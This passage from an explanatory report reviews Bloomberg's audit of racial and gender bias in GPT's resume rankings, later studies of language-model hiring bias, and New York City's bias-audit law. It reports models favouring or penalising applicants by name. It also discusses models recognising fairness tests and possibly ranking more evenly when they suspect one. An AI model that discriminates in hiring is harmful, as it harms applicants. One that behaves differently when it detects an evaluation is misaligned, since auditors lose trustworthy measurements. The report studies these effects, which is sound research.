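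Statisticians can allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times each surname appears and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same surname. With m = 50 and an assumed correlation of 0.02, the variance almost doubles, and 1,000 trials carry about as much information as 500 independent ones. The analyst gap would remain statistically significant, because half its χ² of at least 36.9 is still above the 14.07 threshold, but a borderline result might not. With Bloomberg's raw rankings, a researcher could estimate the correlation, or drop one surname at a time to see whether the gap depends on it.

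### Requiring both size and significance

Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions, which the hiring company pymetrics had screened with algorithms that score applicants on online games. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, with a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of at least 1.96. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. Because testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant results by chance, they also corrected for the number of tests.

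The correction reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6% of those Bommasani and colleagues could test. When they pooled all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. That ratio of 0.90 is above the four-fifths threshold, so the pooled figures hid the positions with large gaps. These results support Bloomberg's decision to report each job separately.

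Their study provides no direct evidence about names, which the games did not use, and most applicants had not stated their race. Even the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), leaves out the significance condition and describes the test as the four-fifths rule alone.

An auditor also could not simply apply their two conditions to Bloomberg's design. Even with a model that favored no group, the groups with the highest and lowest shares would meet both conditions by chance in more than half of all runs of 1,000 trials, because picking the two extremes out of eight groups makes a large difference likely. A test that accounts for this selection requires a gap of about 4.8 percentage points between the highest and lowest shares. The gap for financial analysts under GPT-3.5 was 9.6 points. For software engineers it was about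 6 points if Bloomberg's "36% less" is literal, and about 4 if it is not.

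## Later studies and the audit's place in debates on regulation

GenderBench comes closest to a rerun of Bloomberg's test because it reuses the job advertisements, resumes and names. Other researchers built their own materials and often changed the question they put to the model. Their results therefore don't directly confirm or contradict Bloomberg's figures, but the differences help show which design features matter.

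### Bloomberg's resumes on newer models

Pikuliak's GenderBench tested 12 models from six companies in 2025, including GPT-4o but neither of the models in Bloomberg's audit. Each request contained eight resumes, as in Bloomberg's trials, but all the names suggested the same race. GenderBench paired each request with a second one that kept the resumes in the same order but swapped the men's and women's names. This cancels out the effects of position and resume quality within each pair, whereas Bloomberg relied on averaging over many random assignments. Black applicants never compete with Asian or White ones in GenderBench, so its results cannot be used to check the financial analyst gap or any other racial comparison.

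The gender gaps were small. GenderBench (2025) reports them on a scale from 0, where men and women win equally often, to 1, where one gender always wins. GPT-4o scored 0.101 and the other 11 models between 0.010 and 0.061. If the scale is linear, GPT-4o's first choices split about 55 to 45, and those of the next-highest scorer about 53 to 47. The table of scores doesn't show which gender each model favoured, but the accompanying summary describes either equal treatment or an advantage for women wherever the suite compares the sexes directly, so GPT-4o probably favoured women.

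A second score measures whether the winners' gender follows occupational stereotypes. No model scored above 0.044, and GPT-4o scored 0.009. Bloomberg had read GPT's preference for women in the HR job as a stereotype. These scores give little reason to extend that reading to newer models, although four jobs are very few for measuring this. Pikuliak also warns that most of the suite's tests use a single prompt template and that other wording might give different results.

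### From rankings to scores and callbacks

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, which they obtained through a public records request. They selected the 801 applications that included both a resume and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, pronouns and other cues. Eight models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated each version from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates higher than White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, and when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

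In a separate analysis, they calculated impact ratios for the original, unaltered applications. If an employer selected only candidates who scored 5, GPT-3.5's ratings favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over White ones. At a cut-off of 4 they favoured White applicants, and at 3 the groups were nearly equal, though the estimates are imprecise.

Removing names and pronouns barely changed these ratios, and a simple classifier could still predict race and gender fairly accurately from the redacted text. Following OpenAI's advice to strip names would therefore not guarantee equal outcomes for real applicants, whose resumes differ in more than their names.

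In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious resumes from 0 to 100. They drew work experience, education and skills at random instead of matching the resumes. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, or about 35% of applicants, the chance of advancing would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women than for White men, 1.4 higher for White women and 1.4 lower for Black men. The impact ratio between Black men and Black women would be roughly 0.9, well above the 0.44 in Bloomberg's analyst trials.

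The researchers later added four models. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), their own summary, reports that all five models favoured women and most gave lower scores to Black men. In the GPT-3.5 data, Black applicants overall scored only 0.07 points below White applicants, because Black women's lead over White women offset about half of Black men's shortfall against White men. Merging men and women would have hidden most of this pattern, which Bloomberg could detect with its eight groups.

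Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, also had candidates compete directly, but only two at a time. He gave 22 models a job description and two resumes, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 occupations, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same resumes one at a time, women's advantage was negligible, and no single model showed a significant gap. A forced choice can therefore reveal a preference that doesn't appear in separate scores, which supports Bloomberg's decision to ask for a ranking.

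As in Bloomberg's audit, the models in Rozado's study chose women more often in occupations with a larger share of women (a correlation of 0.48), as one would expect if they associate names with kinds of work. This association changed the size of the preference for women but didn't reverse it. The models chose women more often than men in all 70 occupations, although the difference for carpenters was not significant. They also chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than gender had. An employer who always lists applicants alphabetically would give that advantage to those whose names come first.

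*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* had 14 models assess profiles one at a time, so candidates did not compete with each other. Each model made a yes-or-no callback decision on both profiles in 24,024 pairs that differed only in whether the name was Black or White. GPT-3.5's callback rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White names. It made the same decision on both profiles in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it approved a callback only for the profile with the White name 953 times and only for the one with the Black name 443 times.

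Among the later models, the significant gaps all favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The researchers interpret this as a reversal between model generations, but GPT-3.5 is the only 2023 model in their sample. Gaebler and colleagues' results also complicate this interpretation, because in their test GPT-3.5 already rated minority candidates higher.

### One model, opposite verdicts

Four of these audits included GPT-3.5, and they disagree about whom it favoured:

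| Audit | Task | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Rank eight resumes | Black men's names came first least often for the analyst job | Men's names seldom came first for the HR job |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate from 1 to 5 | Minority candidates higher | Women higher |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Black men lower, Black women higher than White men | Women higher |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Yes or no to a callback | White names favoured | Men favoured by 1.92 points |

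The studies conflict most clearly on gender. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that it favoured men, although both used entry-level jobs and names distinctive of Black and White Americans. The mix of occupations is unlikely to explain the difference, because An and colleagues found the advantage for women both in jobs that employ many women and in jobs that employ few. Their random resume content is also unlikely to explain it, because random differences in quality average out between the sexes over hundreds of thousands of resumes.

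The form of the answer may better explain why the results differ. A slight preference can shift every applicant's score, but it changes a yes-or-no answer only for applicants near the model's threshold. If GPT-3.5 favored men among borderline applicants but gave women slightly higher scores overall, both results could be correct. The instructions also differed. An and colleagues gave the model a brief request with the job title, while in the other study it was told to act as a hiring manager and answer in one word.

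The studies may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* dates its version to May 2023, whereas Gaebler and colleagues used version 0125, from January 2024. OpenAI may have changed the model's behaviour in between. But version differences cannot explain every such conflict. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two resume audits of the same GPT-3.5 version, 0613, of which one found extensive racial and gender bias and the other found neither.

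Black men's names did worse than White men's in An and colleagues' data, and worst of all in Bloomberg's analyst trials, so both audits found the same group at the greatest disadvantage. Two audits are not enough to establish a general rule about GPT-3.5. Counting the studies on each side would not establish one either, because Pikuliak thinks researchers are probably more likely to publish when they find bias.

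### Five current models

These audits used different models, materials and questions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one choice. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, varied only the question. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

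The researchers took 12 profiles in each field and attached 40 names, five for each combination of race and gender. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, or ranked four applications together. In some of the rankings, all four applications were identical except for the name. In others, the researchers disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker applications. They rotated the names in these rankings so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position.

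They planned 36 tests, covering four group comparisons in each of three fields and three formats. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than White names on the five-point scale, a difference that did not remain significant after the correction. The rates at which the models shortlisted Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

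The first set of hiring rankings was too small to detect a gap, so a null result would not have been informative. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added 12,000 more ranked applications after seeing the initial estimate. The combined data rule out a penalty for Black names larger than about a twentieth of a place in a list of four. Their rankings for lending and triage were less precise and could not exclude a penalty as large as the one in the aid study.

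Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. The estimates are too uncertain to show that position had a larger effect, but they do show that its effect was at least comparable.

The instructions allowed ties, and the models tied the four candidates every time when their applications were identical. When the researchers showed the models the request again and asked what it was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. For the disguised rankings, they mentioned a bias test only 2% of the time. When the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models also tied them every time and described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models may therefore have tied the candidates because their applications were equal, rather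 than to hide a racial preference.

### Near-identical resumes and a forced order

A current model might well recognise eight of Bloomberg's near-identical resumes as a test. If it then ranked them more evenly than it would rank ordinary applicants, the audit would understate any bias. This probably doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 put Asian women first in the analyst rankings more than twice as often as Black men, because recognising the test would be more likely to narrow that gap than to create it. The problem is more serious for anyone who reruns Bloomberg's materials on a new model and finds no gap.

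A separate objection concerns the audit's use of a strict ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties because, they argued, a model forced to rank identical applications must answer arbitrarily, with only position having a systematic influence. Bloomberg's data only partly fit that description. Shuffling gave every group about the same positions, yet for two of the eight combinations of job and model, the groups' shares were too uneven to be explained by chance.

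A forced order can, however, make a very small preference look large. Suppose a model scores one candidate 80.3 out of 100 and another 80.0. On a five-point scale both might receive a 4, and in a ranking that allows ties they might tie. If the model has to choose, the first candidate could win every time. The gap in first places then shows that a preference exists, but not how strong it is. Whether this matters in practice depends on the tool. If an employer interviews only the top candidate from a strict ranking, the second candidate would miss an interview because of a slight preference.

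Neither kind of ranking in Vohra and Ravikiran's study matches this situation, because the identical applications always tied and the disguised ones differed in quality. If the quality gaps were large, a mild preference for a name would seldom have changed the order. The researchers tested their analysis by planting disparities in the rankings, and it reliably detected the larger ones, but this does not show that a mild preference would have affected the rankings. Their one-at-a-time ratings avoid this problem and also showed little difference in hiring.

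Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that part of the reversal in the aid study may come from forcing an order. They did not test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so their results cannot overturn Bloomberg's. A direct test would give one model Bloomberg's eight resumes both with and without ties allowed. Until someone runs it, current models seem to show little name bias when allowed to treat equal candidates equally, but their behaviour under a forced choice is less certain.

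### The audit in arguments over regulation

A limited web search found only one clear use of Bloomberg's audit in legal or policy writing, and no bill analysis, legislative testimony or agency comment that cited it. In *Tech@Work*, a post on the labour-law blog OnLabor, Chang (2024) presented the audit as evidence that GPT's rankings met the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact. The post rightly describes the threshold as a step towards a possible finding of discrimination. But its example is the software engineer figures, which Lerner argued the following month could be due to chance. The post does not mention statistical significance or that the reporters tested no commercial hiring product.

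Rubin's *Hidden in Code* (2026), a student note calling for federal rules, uses a different, later study of three models to document racial bias in hiring tools. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes that study. The search was too narrow to rule out other citations of Bloomberg's audit, but it found no evidence that the audit influenced any law.

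The audit also differs from those New York City requires. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent "bias audit". The auditor calculates impact ratios by race and gender from the tool's selection rates. Unlike Bloomberg's figures, these ratios describe a particular hiring tool, but the applicants aren't matched on qualifications, so a gap may reflect differences between them.

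Gaebler and colleagues note that the law requires no action when an audit finds a disparity, and that only nineteen audits appeared in its first six months. Most employers were able to decide that the law did not cover them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024). In an article summarised by NYSSCPA, a New York accountants' society, a workers' lawyer explained that the published audits also omit who was hired or rejected, which makes it hard for lawyers to identify possible victims.

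Courts may obtain more evidence about a tool in use. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.
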